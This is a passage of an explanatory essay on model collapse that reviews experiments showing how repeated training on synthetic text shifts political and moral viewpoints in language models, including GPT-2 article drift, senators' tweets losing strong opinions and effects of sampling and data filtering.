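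The explanation appears to be another experiment, in which Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 only on centrist articles. Keeping 10% real articles prevented the loss of quality, but the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. They did not test accumulation from this starting point, so the experiment can't show that accumulation fails.

The human articles that Wang and colleagues preserved were all centrist. Repeated training brought GPT-2 closer to those articles and further from what it had learned in pretraining, so its left- and right-leaning output fell from 27.1% to 11.8%. The rise in centrist output therefore also doesn't show that the model lost any position in the human training set.

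Whether a rare moral position survives therefore depends on which human texts a developer keeps. A preserved collection with no Kantian essays can keep the model's writing fluent while training erodes whatever Kantian tendency the model started with. The preserved 10% in the balanced run helped because it contained all three political categories.

Wang and colleagues also argue that drift and quality loss have different causes inside the model. They compared 9,216 neurons across 66 versions of GPT-2 and found that the neurons that changed along with drift were largely different from those that changed along with quality loss. This is only a correlation, but it fits the arithmetic for positions that models consistently under-produce, whose share can fall without any sampling error. The December 2025 version of the paper includes simulations in which bias grows this way.

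### Tweets that lose their strong opinions

Kovač and colleagues came closest to the conditions under which developers train models, because their pool kept old data and gained new human writing. They began with tweets that US senators posted in 2021. They trained a model on a sample of these and had it write new tweets, then added those to the pool along with new human ones. In each later round, they trained a new base model on 4,000 tweets drawn from the pool. This method is accumulate-and-subsample with new human text added.

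The researchers ran the loop on five datasets, in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the human data came from the left-wing half of the tweet collection. Another language model, Llama 3.3, scored the political lean of each generated tweet from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right).

Over 20 rounds, the share of neutral tweets rose, while the shares of extreme left and extreme right tweets fell. The shares of moderate tweets on both sides stayed about the same. Tweets with no political content became only slightly more common, so the models kept writing about politics.

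The direction of the average shift depended on the human data:

- When the human tweets leaned strongly to either side, the output became more moderate.
- When they leaned moderately left, the output moved further left.
- When they leaned moderately right, the output ended up left of centre.

Removing neutral tweets from the analysis made this asymmetry stronger. Kovač and colleagues suggest that there were two tendencies, one toward neutrality and the other toward the left. They ran separate chains for each of the four base models and found much the same pattern, with slightly different strengths.

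These are the best available results on thinning in a pool that keeps old data. The share of strong positions fell even though the human text stayed in the pool and more was added. In related runs on the same senators' tweets, the text's quality and overall diversity fell only slightly, so a developer who tracked only those two measures would have had little reason to suspect that strong positions were becoming rarer. Kovač and colleagues did not report test loss, so we don't know whether it stayed flat.

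The sampling method may explain part of the pattern. Kovač and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.5, which makes unlikely words more likely, but they also used min-p sampling with a threshold of 0.2, which removes every token less than a fifth as likely as the most likely one. If a single word decides between two answers, the higher temperature raises an answer with a 2% probability to about 7%, and the threshold then removes it. An answer with a 20% probability rises to about 28% and passes the threshold. Rare positions would disappear while larger minorities gained, which resembles the loss of extreme tweets and the survival of moderate ones. A tweet's politics usually depends on more than one word, though, so this can't be the whole explanation.

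For ordinary tweets, Kovač and colleagues varied the synthetic fraction of each new batch. Quality and diversity barely changed when it was one sixteenth, while at one half or more the losses levelled off at their worst. They also don't report the fraction for the political runs, so we can't tell whether a developer could have kept the strong opinions by adding more human tweets.

Each measurement also used only 250 tweets. A position with a 2% share would appear in about five of them, and one with a 0.2% share would usually not appear. Running each experiment five times helps, but the method is better suited to measuring broad political categories than a single unusual view.

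### Human text that models learn less readily

A model may learn little from a text even if the text stays in the pool. Kovač and colleagues found a possible example with Wikipedia paragraphs, where diversity fell most with an *intermediate* amount of synthetic text.

They suggest that a model learns more readily from text that already fits its tendencies, as synthetic text usually does. When human and synthetic texts are about equally common, the model may learn little from the human ones and mostly from a smaller set of synthetic ones.

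They tested this idea with a simple program that counts whole numbers and is biased toward even ones. When the human data contained only odd numbers, diversity again fell most at intermediate amounts of synthetic data. The pattern also appeared when the data accumulated. This simulation shows that the explanation could work, but not that language models behave this way.

If they do, a Kantian essay might influence a model less than an equally long essay that is closer to what the model usually writes. The old essays would then protect the position less than the human share of the pool suggests.

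Human writing on other subjects may not help preserve moral positions. Kovač and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter text and looked for properties of the human data that predicted losses of quality or diversity. Only three of the 21 statistically significant effects linked the properties of one source's text to losses in another's. A large archive of encyclopedia articles might therefore do little to preserve moral arguments on Reddit, although this analysis measured quality and diversity, not opinions.

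### Does the dominant view win?

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, argue that model collapse threatens communities that have little text online or little money for computing. They predict that each generation of models will over-represent dominant viewpoints and push less common ones out of the data. They expect the losses to include language that social movements use deliberately to change people's attitudes.

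As experimental evidence that viewpoints shift, Jarvis and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues' replace run, in which GPT-2 moved to the right. They don't discuss the runs in which keeping real articles reversed that movement. They also rely on Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), who argue in *Fairness Feedback Loops* that a model's mistakes and biases become part of the data that later models treat as the truth. Jarvis and colleagues describe the datasets in that work as highly controlled and acknowledge that, with enough real data, the distribution may stabilise at a level of bias no worse than the first generation's.

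The political experiments only partly support their prediction. Wang and colleagues' human-written articles were split evenly among three categories, so no view was dominant. The drift instead followed GPT-2's existing bias, because the original model already wrote far more right-leaning articles than left-leaning ones. In Kovač and colleagues' experiment, tweets drawn entirely from the left-wing half became more neutral, so the dominant view in the human data weakened.

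The model's initial views seem to predict these results better than the most common view in the new training data does. This explanation also fits Roe and colleagues' finding that seeded traits often return to the original model's level. The argument by Jarvis and colleagues fits the results better if "dominant" means dominant in the text that shaped the original model. For example, a model that learned from the web that it is acceptable to lie to a murderer would probably drift toward that view, even if a developer fine-tuned it on essays evenly divided on the question.

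Other results support the concern about rare groups. In the senators' tweets, the share of strong opinions at both ends shrank. In the biography experiment by Proskurina and colleagues, a model trained on synthetic text became much worse at recognising male nurses. Both changes happened without the writing breaking down first.

Jarvis and colleagues also ran a small experiment on languages. They generated new sentences for several languages, added them to the human sentences, and scored everything with GPT-2. The scores became more alike across languages, which they call a sign of homogenisation. But they added the same number of new sentences for each language, so the experiment couldn't show any language losing share to another.

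For moral positions, their most useful argument concerns the proportion of synthetic text. Generated text is easy to produce everywhere, while human writing depends on people having the time and resources to produce it. Synthetic text may therefore make up a larger share of the data for a community that writes little than for a larger community. Under the earlier formula for fresh human text, two positions with the same pass-on rate could then have very different outcomes, depending on how much people still write about each question.

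Filtering can make rare moral positions even rarer before any retraining begins. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a widely used collection of web text, excludes any page that contained any of about 400 listed words. Jarvis and colleagues note that this also removed pages in which marginalised groups had reclaimed some of those words.
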